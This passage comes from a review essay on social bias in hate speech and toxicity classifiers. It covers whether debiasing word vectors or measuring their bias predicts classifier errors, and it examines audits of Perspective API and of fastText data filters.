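| Reweighted | debiased | 0.881 | 0.647 | 0.007 | 0.024 |

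Here debiased vectors alone cut FPED by two thirds, about as much as swapping did. Part of that reduction may reflect a weaker classifier rather than less bias, since template AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.05 wherever debiased vectors replaced GloVe.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Zhang and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues for their debiased vectors but don't say whether they debiased GloVe themselves or used the published set, which is a version of word2vec. If they used the published set, they changed the corpus and the algorithm along with the gender association. Park and colleagues compared word2vec with debiased word2vec, so theirs is the better controlled test. In both studies, balancing the labels narrowed the gap a lot, and also debiasing the vectors narrowed it a little further.

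### English and Turkish tweets

Debiasing seems to have little effect on accuracy. Şahinuç, Yilmaz and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of gender bias on hate speech detection*, used 20,000 English and 20,000 Turkish tweets about gender, labelled hateful, offensive or normal. They used pretrained FastText vectors with FastText's text classifier. Hard debiasing lowered weighted F1 from 0.712 to 0.709 in English and raised it from 0.655 to 0.663 in Turkish, averaged over ten splits of the data.

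Turkish pronouns don't mark gender, so the researchers used "kadın" (woman) minus "adam" (man) as the gender direction instead of "she" minus "he". They suggest this as a reason for the different results. The changes are small enough that they could also be due to chance, and the researchers don't report how much the results vary between splits.

The study's most interesting evidence is a single Turkish sentence about a conference preparing a feminist women's strike. The classifier labeled it hate speech with the original vectors and normal with the debiased ones. Şahinuç and colleagues suggest that debiasing moved words such as "feminist" away from hateful words. Debiasing should produce this kind of correction, but one example can't show that false positives about women fell overall, and the study reports no error rates by group.

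### Errors by author and by target

*Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test on real posts. They applied hard and soft debiasing, separately for gender and race, to word2vec, FastText and GloVe, and kept the vectors frozen while training a bidirectional GRU on them. To test whether a classifier wrongly flags posts by members of a group, they used MTC-E, a dataset of 83,077 tweets labelled with each author's gender and race. They also used the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which has 44,671 posts and identifies the group each offensive post targets, so it can show whether the classifier misses abuse of that group.

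Sun and colleagues say their GloVe vectors were trained on 2 billion tweets, but they link to the set trained on Wikipedia and newswire. They probably used the linked set, because their vectors have 300 dimensions and Stanford's Twitter vectors have at most 200. Their contrast between "news-based" and "tweet-based" vectors therefore doesn't hold.

They first measured bias in the vectors with three scores. MAC should be close to 1, and the analogy and sentiment scores should be close to 0. The analogy score compares differences such as "male" minus "doctor" and "female" minus "nurse". The sentiment score compares how far gender terms are from positive and from negative words.

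| Vectors | Debiasing | MAC, gender | MAC, race | Analogy, gender | Analogy, race | Sentiment, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | none | 0.813 | 0.946 | 0.147 | 0.493 | −0.016 |
| word2vec | hard | 0.823 | 0.945 | 0.139 | 0.440 | −0.015 |
| word2vec | soft | 0.896 | 0.964 | 0.212 | 0.509 | 0.010 |
| FastText | none | 0.592 | 0.725 | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.010 |
| FastText | hard | 0.767 | 0.724 | 0.220 | 0.456 | 0.011 |
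| FastText | soft | 0.695 | 0.837 | 0.220 | 0.365 | 0.012 |
| GloVe | none | 0.803 | 0.911 | 0.095 | 0.402 | 0.038 |
| GloVe | hard | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.099 | 0.291 | 0.028 |
| GloVe | soft | 0.817 | 0.958 | 0.122 | 0.218 | 0.033 |

The scores often conflict on whether debiasing worked. Soft debiasing of word2vec brought MAC for gender closer to 1 but moved the analogy score further from 0. FastText looks the most biased by MAC and analogies, yet has the sentiment score closest to 0 before debiasing. The word lists are also very short. "Caucasian" and "America" are the only terms for white people, and MAC for gender uses six neutral words, including "chair" and "loud". None of the six is a term of abuse, so a better MAC is weak evidence about the association with abuse, which matters most for toxicity.

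Debiasing hardly changed the classifiers' overall performance. On MTC-E, no F1 score changed by more than 0.013. On SBIC, word2vec and GloVe did slightly worse in every debiased version, by 0.023 at most, while FastText stayed about the same.

Debiasing mostly produced small, statistically insignificant changes in how errors differed between author groups. Before debiasing, the classifiers were no more likely to flag harmless tweets by non-white authors than by white authors. They were less likely to miss hateful tweets by non-white authors, with odds 18 to 24 per cent lower. Soft debiasing of FastText produced the largest change, raising the odds of wrongly flagging tweets by women, relative to men, by about 28 per cent (p = 0.07). Sun and colleagues write that hard debiasing reduced false positives for women relative to men, but their coefficients show an increase for word2vec and FastText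 and no change for GloVe.

The one clear exception is in the errors by target. With the original word2vec vectors, the classifier's odds of missing abuse of women were about a third lower than its odds of missing abuse of men. After either kind of debiasing, the odds for women were about 30 per cent higher than those for men. This change was significant for both methods (p = 0.041 for hard debiasing, 0.042 for soft), but the difference between women and men after debiasing was not.

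The two significant tests are weaker evidence than they appear. Sun and colleagues made 18 such comparisons for targets, so about one should have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The two significant comparisons also share a baseline, so if the classifier with the original word2vec vectors happened to do unusually well on abuse of women, both debiased versions would look worse beside it. The paper lists 38,880 posts aimed at Black people, but SBIC has only about 25,000 offensive posts in total, so the figure probably counts annotations, several to a post. If the tests also treated each annotation as a separate post, the p-values are too low.

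The other results do not show that debiasing is harmless either. Hard debiasing of FastText multiplied the odds of missing abuse of Black people, relative to abuse of white people, by 2.5, and soft debiasing of GloVe cut those relative odds by 70 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. Only 660 items target white people by the paper's count, and about 100 of those are in the test set, so the study could easily have missed large effects.

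Sun and colleagues also looked at the posts whose scores rose most after soft debiasing. With word2vec, the score for "Well that's ok-you're a girl" rose from 0.16 to 0.69. They take such cases as a sign that debiasing helps a classifier recognise stereotypes. But they looked only at posts that moved towards a hateful label, and with the same vectors the classifier missed more abuse of women overall.

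Sun and colleagues present their word2vec result as confirmation of Park and colleagues' finding that debiased word2vec increases gender bias. They also cite Şahinuç and colleagues for a similar effect with FastText, although that study measured only accuracy. The two word2vec results agree only loosely, because both show more bias but in different kinds of error. Park and colleagues' classifiers flagged sentences about women too often, and debiasing widened the gap in false positives. In Sun and colleagues' data, debiasing made the classifier less likely to flag abuse aimed at women.

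## Whether bias scores of the vectors predict bias in the classifier

A researcher can compute a vector bias score in minutes, but measuring a classifier's bias requires training the classifier and finding test posts labelled by group, which are scarce. If the score predicted the classifier's errors, a developer could choose the fairest vectors without training a classifier. Many researchers have worked as if it did. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences. They knew of no earlier study that had checked whether reducing bias in vectors reduces it in applications.

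Three studies have tested whether bias scores of static word vectors predict bias in hate speech detection, with conflicting results. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no general relation. Katô and Miyao argued that this study had compared two different biases, but they found little more evidence of a relation after correcting the mismatch. Sun and colleagues reported significant relations for some errors.

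### Making vectors more and less biased

To get a range of bias scores, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues made versions of their word2vec and FastText vectors that were more or less biased. One method changes the corpus before training. Deleting sentences that fit a stereotype, such as those about female housekeepers, weakens the stereotyped association, and deleting sentences that contradict the stereotype strengthens it. They deleted less than 5 per cent of the text. The other method, Attract-Repel, changes vectors after training. It moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. They avoided hard debiasing. It leaves a word's neighbours mostly in place, so they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the classifier.

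For each version, they computed WEAT (which compares two groups' associations with two sets of words) and retrained the CNN with the vectors frozen. They compared the WEAT scores with the CNN's gaps in precision and recall between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women. If WEAT predicted classifier bias, higher scores should accompany larger gaps, regardless of the method or algorithm.

In English, WEAT scores didn't predict bias in the classifier. The precision gap showed no relation to WEAT. The recall gap had a moderate positive correlation with WEAT when the researchers altered the vectors with Attract-Repel, and a moderate negative one when they altered the corpus. Both correlations were stronger with FastText. (The paper shows these results as scatterplots, without coefficients.) The two correlations cancel out when pooled, but their opposite signs mean that the same change in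 WEAT can go with a wider or a narrower recall gap, depending on how the researchers produced it. WEAT therefore does not measure some property of the vectors that the classifier uses.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote new WEAT word lists for Spanish because nearly all the nouns for science and the arts in the existing translation are grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. WEAT again did not generally correlate with the classifier's performance gaps between women and other targets. The only clear correlation for gender was a negative one with the precision gap, using FastText. To measure bias against migrants, they compared first names common among migrants with other Spanish names. WEAT correlated positively with the recall gap only with FastText and an altered corpus, which they attributed to noise, and it correlated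 negatively with the precision gap with word2vec.

The Spanish results are weaker evidence than the English ones because they have fewer data points and because first names are rare in tweets, where people use account names instead. For gender, the researchers also seem to have altered the vectors using pleasant and unpleasant words but measured their bias with words for science and the arts, so the score may have missed much of the change.

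The vectors can affect the classifier in ways that WEAT doesn't capture, so even the clear English result doesn't show that they are irrelevant. In the same study, switching from FastText to word2vec reversed the precision gap between the sexes.

### Why FastText might be less predictable

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also tested coreference resolution, which here means working out which person a pronoun refers to. They used WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun either fits or contradicts the stereotype of a job, such as "he" or "she" for a physician. A biased system does better on the sentences that fit the stereotype. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with this difference in performance for word2vec, but none for FastText.

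Their explanation is that FastText words share character sequences, so changing how often one word appears in the corpus changes the vectors of many others. When someone tries to alter one word's associations, all the words that share its sequences also influence the result. This could make FastText slower to learn an association and harder to debias.

The later study casts doubt on this account. When Katô and Miyao chose word lists that matched the pronoun task, FastText was as predictable as word2vec.

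### Matching the score to the outcome

Katô and Miyao objected that the original comparison mixed up different biases. The three English versions of WEAT measured whether vectors link men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. If the vector for "algebra" is closer to "he" than to "she", that gives little reason to expect a hate speech classifier to treat tweets about men and women differently.

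They therefore took their word lists from the test data. For hate speech, the hateful words included "evil", "idiot" and "stupid", and the harmless ones included "thanks", "win" and "liked". For pronoun resolution, they used the stereotyped jobs in WinoBias. They compared 45 versions of the vectors at a time: the original set, 20 sets from altered corpora and 24 from Attract-Repel with different settings. This was more than twice as many as in the earlier study. They measured the gap between men and women, and also the gap between tweets that a language model judged to be in white-sounding or African American-sounding English.

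The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, between WEAT and the classifier's gaps. "Standard" means the original WEAT lists for gender or race.

| Outcome | word2vec, matched lists | word2vec, standard lists | FastText, matched lists | FastText, standard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun resolution, all gaps | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
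| Hate speech, men and women, precision | −0.11 | −0.08 to −0.03 | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.19 |
| Hate speech, men and women, recall | 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, white- and African American-sounding, precision | 0.24 | −0.07 to −0.03 | 0.09 | −0.17 to −0.12 |
| Hate speech, white- and African American-sounding, recall | −0.20 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.13 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

For pronoun resolution, matching the lists turned almost no correlation into a very strong one. But changing the list changed both the measurement and the associations that Katô and Miyao strengthened and weakened, because they used expanded versions of each list to alter the vectors. The strong result shows that moving the words for jobs towards or away from "he" and "she" changes how a system resolves pronouns, and that WEAT detects the change if it uses those same words. It doesn't show that a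 developer could use WEAT to rank unaltered vectors. A WEAT score of zero also doesn't guarantee fairness, since the pronoun system in their experiments still had an F1 gap of about 0.1 at that score.

For hate speech, the correlations stayed small. The largest for gender was 0.33 (recall with word2vec, p = 0.021), which would account for about 11 per cent of the variation in the rankings. Katô and Miyao ran 96 tests on hate speech, covering both algorithms, both kinds of bias, all the word lists and a second vector score (a version of RNSB). If there were no relation, about five tests would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Only this one did, so this result alone is not evidence of a relation.

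All eight correlations for WEAT with matched lists have the sign expected if bias in the vectors carries over to the classifier. If vectors link men more strongly than women with hateful words, the classifier should catch more of the hate aimed at men but also flag more harmless tweets about them. Recall for men should then rise relative to women, and precision should fall. For race, the order of the lists predicts the opposite signs. But precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions anyway, so the eight correlations amount to about four independent results, which would all have the predicted sign by chance one time in 16. With 45 sets of vectors, a true correlation of 0.3 would reach significance only about half the time, so the study can't rule out a weak relation in the predicted direction.

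### Hateful words and hateful posts

Katô and Miyao suggest that the pronoun and hate speech tasks differ in how much depends on a single word. WEAT measures how close one word is to another. WinoBias tests nearly the same thing, since the system has to link a pronoun to one of two jobs. In hate speech detection, a post can contain a hateful word without being hateful, as when someone writes "I hate Mondays" or quotes an insult to object to it. The classifier's decision depends on the rest of the post, which the vector score doesn't measure.

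They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. Their decision to treat tweets labelled "abusive" as hate speech, along with those labelled "hateful", counts against it somewhat, because hostile words should predict this broader label better than they would predict hate speech in the narrow sense.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that a detector of bias in a language model's internal representations had an AUC of 1.0 on sentences constructed to differ in a group marker, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. Similarly, the signal that a bias score detects in isolated word vectors could be too diluted in an ordinary post to measurably affect the classifier's errors.

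The choice of words could also have weakened the correlation. Katô and Miyao removed three slurs for women from the candidates for the hateful list because they are associated with women. This keeps the "hateful" and "female" lists separate, but the slurs still appear in the tweets used to train the classifier, and they may be an important part of how it links women with abuse.

Alternatively, the labels may outweigh the effect of the vectors. The CNN trained on about 76,000 labelled tweets, many of which must contain common words such as "he" and "she", so it can learn how to treat those words largely from the labels, even with frozen vectors. Rarer identity terms would be a better test of the vectors' effect.

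### Regressions by target and by author

Sun and colleagues were more positive, concluding that vector scores reliably predict bias by target but not by author. They compared MAC, the analogy score and the sentiment score with the errors of their bidirectional GRU. For abuse aimed at particular groups, five of the seven relations they examined were significant. Fairer values of MAC and the analogy score went with fewer missed posts about Black and Asian people, relative to white people. A fairer sentiment score went with fewer missed posts about women, relative to men. They found no significant relation for errors by author.

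The coefficients for MAC were −4.07 for Asian targets and −1.84 for Black targets. If these come from logistic regressions, like the study's other models, a 0.1 rise in MAC was associated with odds of a miss about a third lower for Asian targets and 17 per cent lower for Black targets.

The main weakness is the small number of vector sets. Three public sets, each in an original, a hard-debiased and a soft-debiased version, give only nine values of each score for gender and nine for race. The thousands of posts in the test data don't increase that number. If the regressions treated every post as a separate observation, they would make the relation look far more certain than nine sets of vectors justify. Sun and colleagues don't explain how they dealt with this.

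The nine sets also come from only three families, which differ in corpus, vocabulary and algorithm. FastText has the lowest MAC for race in every version, so a relation between MAC and missed abuse could partly be due to some other difference between FastText and the other two families.

Comparing versions of the same vectors avoids that problem, and the results for race are fairly consistent. Soft debiasing raised MAC for race in all three families. It also lowered the odds of missing abuse of Asian people, relative to white people, by 34 per cent with word2vec, 56 per cent with FastText and 45 per cent with GloVe. For Black people, the reductions ranged from 25 to 70 per cent. None of these changes was significant on its own, and they all depend on the same few posts about white people. The relative odds would also fall if the classifiers missed more abuse of white people.

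The result for women is less certain. Soft debiasing moved word2vec's sentiment score closer to zero, which should be fairer, yet the classifier then missed more abuse of women. In a rough check using the published figures for all nine sets of vectors, the signed score has a correlation of 0.70 with the log odds of missing abuse of women, relative to men. Without the original word2vec vectors, the correlation drops to 0.52, which is not significant with only eight sets. The score's distance from zero, which is how it should measure bias, has a correlation of only 0.35.

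The direction of the results for race is also surprising. According to the vector route, weakening the link between a group's name and hostile words should make a classifier miss more abuse of that group, not less. But most of the words that MAC uses for race, such as "chair", "house" and "smart", aren't hostile. If MAC does predict these errors, it probably does so for some other reason.

Their account of overall error rates is hard to follow. They write that the author data showed no significant association, then describe several significant associations in the same data. They also say that fairer sentiment scores went with fewer false positives in both datasets, but the coefficient for the target data is positive, which indicates more false positives.

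### What could explain the disagreement

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Katô and Miyao found no significant correlations when they compared dialects, which is close to comparing authors, and Sun and colleagues also found no relation for authors. The results conflict on errors grouped by target, where the study designs differ in nearly every respect.

| | Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Katô and Miyao | Sun and colleagues |
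|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | word2vec and FastText, trained on tweets | word2vec and FastText, trained on tweets | public word2vec, FastText and GloVe |
| Source of variation | altered corpus, Attract-Repel | altered corpus, Attract-Repel | three public sets, hard and soft debiasing |
| Versions per comparison | at most 22 | 45 | 9 |
| Words in the score | careers, science, arts | hateful and harmless words from the test data | stereotyped jobs, neutral words, sentiment words |
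| Outcome by target | precision and recall, men and women | precision, recall and F1, men and women | missed abuse, by gender and race |

One reason may be the kind of abuse in Sun and colleagues' target data, where posts often express prejudice through jokes and stereotypes, without a slur. Their analogy score measures stereotypes about jobs and social roles, so it may match those posts better than it would match openly hostile tweets. This would fit Katô and Miyao's argument that a score has to measure the same bias as the outcome, although their own matched lists didn't produce a strong correlation for hate speech.

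Pooling may also explain why the studies disagree. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found correlations of opposite sign for recall when they separated vectors trained on altered corpora from vectors modified with Attract-Repel. Katô and Miyao's tables combine the two methods, so small overall correlations could hide the same split. Sun and colleagues pool vectors from different corpora and algorithms, which could create an overall correlation even if none exists among vectors that share a corpus and algorithm.

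The studies also measured different kinds of unfairness. Sun and colleagues measured false positives only by author, and the other two studies used precision instead of false positive rates. None of the three related vector scores to the false positive rate on harmless posts that mention a group, such as "I am a gay man", although the vector route's clearest prediction is about that rate. None covered sexuality, and only the Spanish experiment and the comparisons by race went beyond gender.

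Katô and Miyao's study is the most informative of the three, given the numbers of vectors and tests. It suggests that any general relation between vector scores and errors in hate speech detection is weak. Sun and colleagues' results for race are worth repeating with many more sets of vectors, but they aren't strong enough to justify choosing vectors by MAC.

### The same question for contextual models

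In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 contextual models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on two toxicity datasets and measured how much the false positive rate varied between groups. They correlated this variation with the variation in two bias scores, CEAT (a version of WEAT for contextual models) and ILPS (which measures how much naming a group raises the probability of a pleasant or unpleasant word).

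The correlations were inconsistent. For race, ILPS had a correlation of 0.73 with the variation in false positives on one dataset and −0.37 on the other. For CEAT, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.28. Cao and colleagues then replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with toxic words such as "idiot" and non-toxic ones such as "thank", and all six correlations rose:

| Group | Jigsaw comments, original words | Jigsaw comments, toxic words | HateXplain posts, original words | HateXplain posts, toxic words |
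|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.12 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Race | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Religion | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

This supports Katô and Miyao's argument for matching the words to the outcome, but the effect is modest. With 19 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant, and only one of the six does. Using variation also ignores which group the bias is against, so a model that associates Muslims with toxic words but wrongly flags comments about Christians would count as consistent.

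Steed and colleagues compared identity terms within a single model, RoBERTa. Terms with more negative associations before fine-tuning tended to have higher false positive rates afterwards, with a correlation of 0.59. "Gay" and "homosexual" had both strongly negative associations and high false positive rates. Their regressions suggest that the training comments explain most of this correlation, because people use the same words in similar ways in the pretraining text and the labelled comments. When they added random noise to the model's word vectors, the typical bias fell slightly, but the bias against "gay" didn't. So the scores can be used to identify terms likely to have high false positive rates, even if changing the scores does little to lower those rates. None of the three studies of static vectors compared individual terms in this way.

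Some evidence points the other way. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) trained a language model to be less biased on one task, then fine-tuned it on another without further debiasing, and reports that the approach was effective. The tasks included hate speech and toxicity detection. The method changes the whole model by training on labelled examples, so the result doesn't show that removing an association from word vectors would have the same effect. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) found that how easily gender could be extracted from a model's representations tracked bias in its outputs much better than CEAT did.

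Unlike Cao and colleagues, Elsafoury also reports, in *Thesis Distillation*, that two bias scores correlate positively with unfairness in toxicity detection. The comparison covers only BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and most of the correlations aren't significant. RoBERTa is a clear exception in the underlying figures, which come from Elsafoury's study of offensive stereotyping in language models. It had the highest gender score on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyped sentences, but the smallest gender gaps in both false and true positive rates. Elsafoury recommends that future work look for causes instead of correlations. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023), bias in the training data affected the fairness of toxicity classifiers more than bias in the pretrained model did.

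Newer findings on large language models are still mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that earlier studies found weak links between internal and external bias after fine-tuning, but stronger ones when researchers used prompts or had models write summaries. This pattern makes sense because the labels used in fine-tuning can override what the model learned before. But prompting doesn't guarantee a strong link. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), giving language models a political persona could greatly shift their answers to a political questionnaire. The persona also had a statistically significant effect on hate speech judgements in all eight models, but it wasn't the dominant influence.

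## Word vectors in deployed moderation and data filters

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers trained the classifiers themselves, so they knew which vectors each one contained. Outsiders seldom know this about the systems that moderate real comments. Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service, is unusually well documented, but its documentation still has large gaps. The service launched in 2017 and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that use or study it.

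### Perspective's models

Perspective began with a CNN. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reports that Jigsaw developed it in 2017 and trained it on comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the New York Times, but doesn't name its word vectors. Jigsaw could have used GloVe, learned its own vectors from comments or started from random numbers. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which used Perspective to score text from language models, also describes a CNN trained on proprietary comments without naming the vectors.

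In 2017, ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* blamed Perspective's biases on word2vec. After contact with the Perspective team, ConceptNet added a correction in April 2018 saying that the system did not literally build on word2vec. Perspective could still have used GloVe, FastText or Jigsaw's own vectors.

A later design distilled a multilingual BERT model into a separate CNN for each language, according to *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022). Distillation trains a small, fast model to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The paper doesn't name the CNNs' word vectors either. Even if these CNNs looked up each word in a fixed table, they learned what to flag from a contextual model.

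The newest documented model has no word vectors at all. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a Charformer, a transformer that reads text as bytes, the numeric codes in which computers store characters. It looks up a learned vector for each byte and combines neighbouring vectors into blocks of one to four bytes. For the "d" in a comment that begins with "idiot", the blocks might be "d", "id", "idi" and "idio". A small linear layer scores each block, and the model converts the scores at position $i$ into weights $P_{b,i}$ that add up to 1. It then takes the weighted sum of the block vectors $X_{b,i}$:

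$$\hat X_i=\sum_{b=1}^{4}P_{b,i}\,X_{b,i}$$

Averaging neighbouring positions halves the length of the sequence, and a standard transformer processes the result. The model therefore learns which pieces of words are useful, which also helps it handle deliberately altered spellings. It has no table entry for "gay" that someone could inspect or debias, but it could still have learned associations with the word during pretraining on about 4.6 billion comments and messages, as well as web text in many languages.

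Jigsaw launched the Charformer on December 9, 2021, for ten languages that were new to Perspective. English and the other existing languages kept their older models, although Lees and colleagues planned to move them to the Charformer. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists the Charformer as the model used in Perspective but doesn't specify the languages, so it is unclear which model scored English comments after 2021. The switch would have made little difference to accuracy in English, where the Charformer had an AUC of 0.977 and the existing service 0.974.

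Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and is offering no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to compare scores between groups, but not to score new sentences or retrain the model.

### Audits of Perspective

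ConceptNet's 2017 audit consisted of a few sentences typed into the public demo, some of them from its own tutorial on biased sentiment classifiers.

| Sentence | Toxicity | Changed word | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello, my name is Emily" | 4% | Shaniqua | 21% |
| "Let's go get Italian food" | 9% | Mexican | 29% |
| "Christianity is a major world religion" | 37% | Islam | 66% |

A critic chose these examples, and they don't establish an error rate. But only one word changes in each pair, so that word must cause the difference, though it is harder to explain why.

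The Perspective team told ConceptNet that names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because they were missing from the model's vocabulary, while all the typical white American names were in it. The higher scores would then reflect a fault in how the model handled unknown words rather than a learned association. This could explain the scores for names, but it is a poor explanation for those of "Islam" and "Mexican", which almost any English vocabulary would contain.

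Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* attributes the bias to the training labels. Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels before release, but a second audit found that most training comments containing identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic. This explanation has the best support, because adding harmless comments narrowed the gaps. That result doesn't rule out a contribution from the word vectors, since rebalancing the labels can offset that too.

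In Vasserman's examples, a "naively trained" model gave a score of 0.82 to an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today, and 0.46 to a sentence defining a Muslim as someone who practises Islam. Using template tests, Mitchell and colleagues found an improvement between early versions of Perspective similar to the one Borkan and colleagues measured. The later distilled model had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.0 for every English identity term. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* takes these results as evidence that the model was unbiased, but this conclusion is too generous, given how much smaller Borkan and colleagues' improvement was on real comments.

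Lees and colleagues tested the Charformer on about 2 million template sentences in 12 languages. Most AUCs by group were above 0.7, but for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" the BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, no better than guessing, which points to false positives. After further training on Civil Comments data, the model's accuracy on real posts from that dataset was 94.2 per cent overall and 82.6 per cent for the worst of eight identity groups. Either false positives or missed abuse could explain the gap, because accuracy counts both as errors. Both tests also seem to have used a 102-million-parameter version, while Jigsaw deployed one with 268 million.

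Hartmann and colleagues cite outside audits in which Perspective flagged LGBTQ content, reclaimed slurs and African American English too often, and others in which it missed hate against marginalised groups. In one comparison between languages, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Audits also go out of date because Jigsaw retrained the model without letting users choose a fixed version, so two sound audits from different years can produce different results. When researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* collection with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, a net drop of 49 per cent in the number labelled toxic.

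### Filters built with fastText

Developers also use toxicity classifiers to clean the text on which they train language models. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) built two such filters for Dolma, a corpus of 3 trillion tokens, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "NSFW" content. They trained both with fastText on comments from the first Jigsaw challenge, ran them on sentences from Common Crawl and deleted every sentence that scored above a threshold.

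A filter built with fastText does not necessarily contain the pretrained FastText vectors. By default, fastText's classifier starts with random vectors and trains them on the labelled examples. A developer can load pretrained vectors instead, as Badjatiya and colleagues did in one of their tests. Soldaini and colleagues report training their own classifiers on the Jigsaw comments, and they mention no pretrained vectors in their main account.

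The classifier itself is very simple. As *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) sets out, it averages the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of the words in a text and multiplies the average by a matrix $B$:

$$y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i,\qquad z=By$$

The softmax function then converts $z$ into a probability for each class. Averaging discards word order, so the classifier can also learn vectors for n-grams (short sequences of words), such as "not stupid", and include them in the average. N-grams share a limited number of slots, as character sequences do in FastText's vectors. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) uses 10 million slots if the classifier includes only word pairs.

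With two classes, all this reduces to one number per word. If $b$ is the row of $B$ for "toxic" minus the row for "harmless", each word contributes $s_i=b\cdot x_i$, and the toxicity score is

$$p=\sigma\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\right)$$

Suppose training gives "gay" a value of 6 and every other word −1, and the classifier uses no n-grams. A five-word sentence containing "gay" averages 0.4 and scores 0.60. A 20-word sentence containing it averages −0.65 and scores 0.34. With a threshold of 0.4, the filter would delete the short sentence and keep the long one.

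If the vectors started out random, the value for "gay" comes entirely from the labelled comments, and no associations from a general corpus enter the classifier. The classifier can still easily learn to associate "gay" with toxicity from those comments. Dolma's training comments come from Wikipedia discussion pages, the same kind of source in which Dixon and colleagues found "gay" far more common in toxic comments than overall.

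Soldaini and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4, which removed between 5.5 and 7.3 per cent of the content. They also tried 0.0004, which removed between 29.1 and 34.9 per cent. Language models with 1.2 billion parameters generally did better on downstream tests with the stricter filter, but the researchers needed to keep more text. They planned stricter thresholds for future versions. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.0004 would delete both sentences about gay people. The researchers' experiments measured the quality of the language models, not how many harmless sentences about each group the filters deleted.

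The filters may also have influenced newer word vectors. Stanford trained its largest 2024 GloVe set on part of Dolma, so the filters had probably already removed some hostile sentences about identity groups, and some harmless ones, from the training text. Whether this weakened the association between identity terms and abuse depends on which kind of sentence the filters removed more often.

Other developers used contextual models for the same job. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a filter made by fine-tuning DeBERTaV3, a relative of BERT, on 320,000 comments from the two Jigsaw challenges. On 50,000 web documents, its scores correlated with Perspective's at 0.8. The developers wanted to reproduce Perspective, so the filter succeeded by their standard, but it may also reproduce Perspective's errors on identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective itself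 to filter training data. They warn that the same tool was often used to evaluate the finished models, so the evaluation could not reveal what the filter had wrongly removed.

It is hard to tell how common static vectors are in current filters. Soldaini and colleagues complain that makers of commercial models disclose little or nothing about their training data.

### Why an audit can't isolate the vectors

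Suppose an auditor sends the same harmless comments to two services. Service A uses GloVe and flags 12 per cent of comments that mention gay people and 4 per cent of the rest. Service B uses no word vectors and flags 6 per cent and 3 per cent. The gap is 8 percentage points for A and 3 for B, but the audit doesn't establish that GloVe caused the difference, because the two companies probably also used different labelled comments, networks and thresholds.

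The threshold alone can produce a difference this large. For example, a classifier might score 30 of 100 harmless comments about gay people above 0.5 and 5 above 0.9, but score 10 of 100 other harmless comments above 0.5 and 4 above 0.9. With the same word vectors, the gap between the two groups would be 20 percentage points at the lower threshold and 1 point at the higher one.

Even the meaning of a Perspective threshold is uncertain. *RealToxicityPrompts* treats a score above 0.5 as toxic and interprets the score as a probability because Jigsaw calibrated it. But Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that were half toxic. If so, on a site where 10 per cent of comments are toxic, a comment that scores 0.5 has only about a 10 per cent chance of being toxic, assuming that toxic and harmless comments each score as they did in Jigsaw's data.

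Distillation is another possible source of bias. A study listed on Jigsaw's research page found that models distilled from large language models often have hidden drawbacks, especially identity-based bias. A gap in how Perspective's distilled CNNs treat different identity terms could have come from the labels, the original BERT model, the distillation or the CNNs' own word vectors, and outsiders could not tell which.

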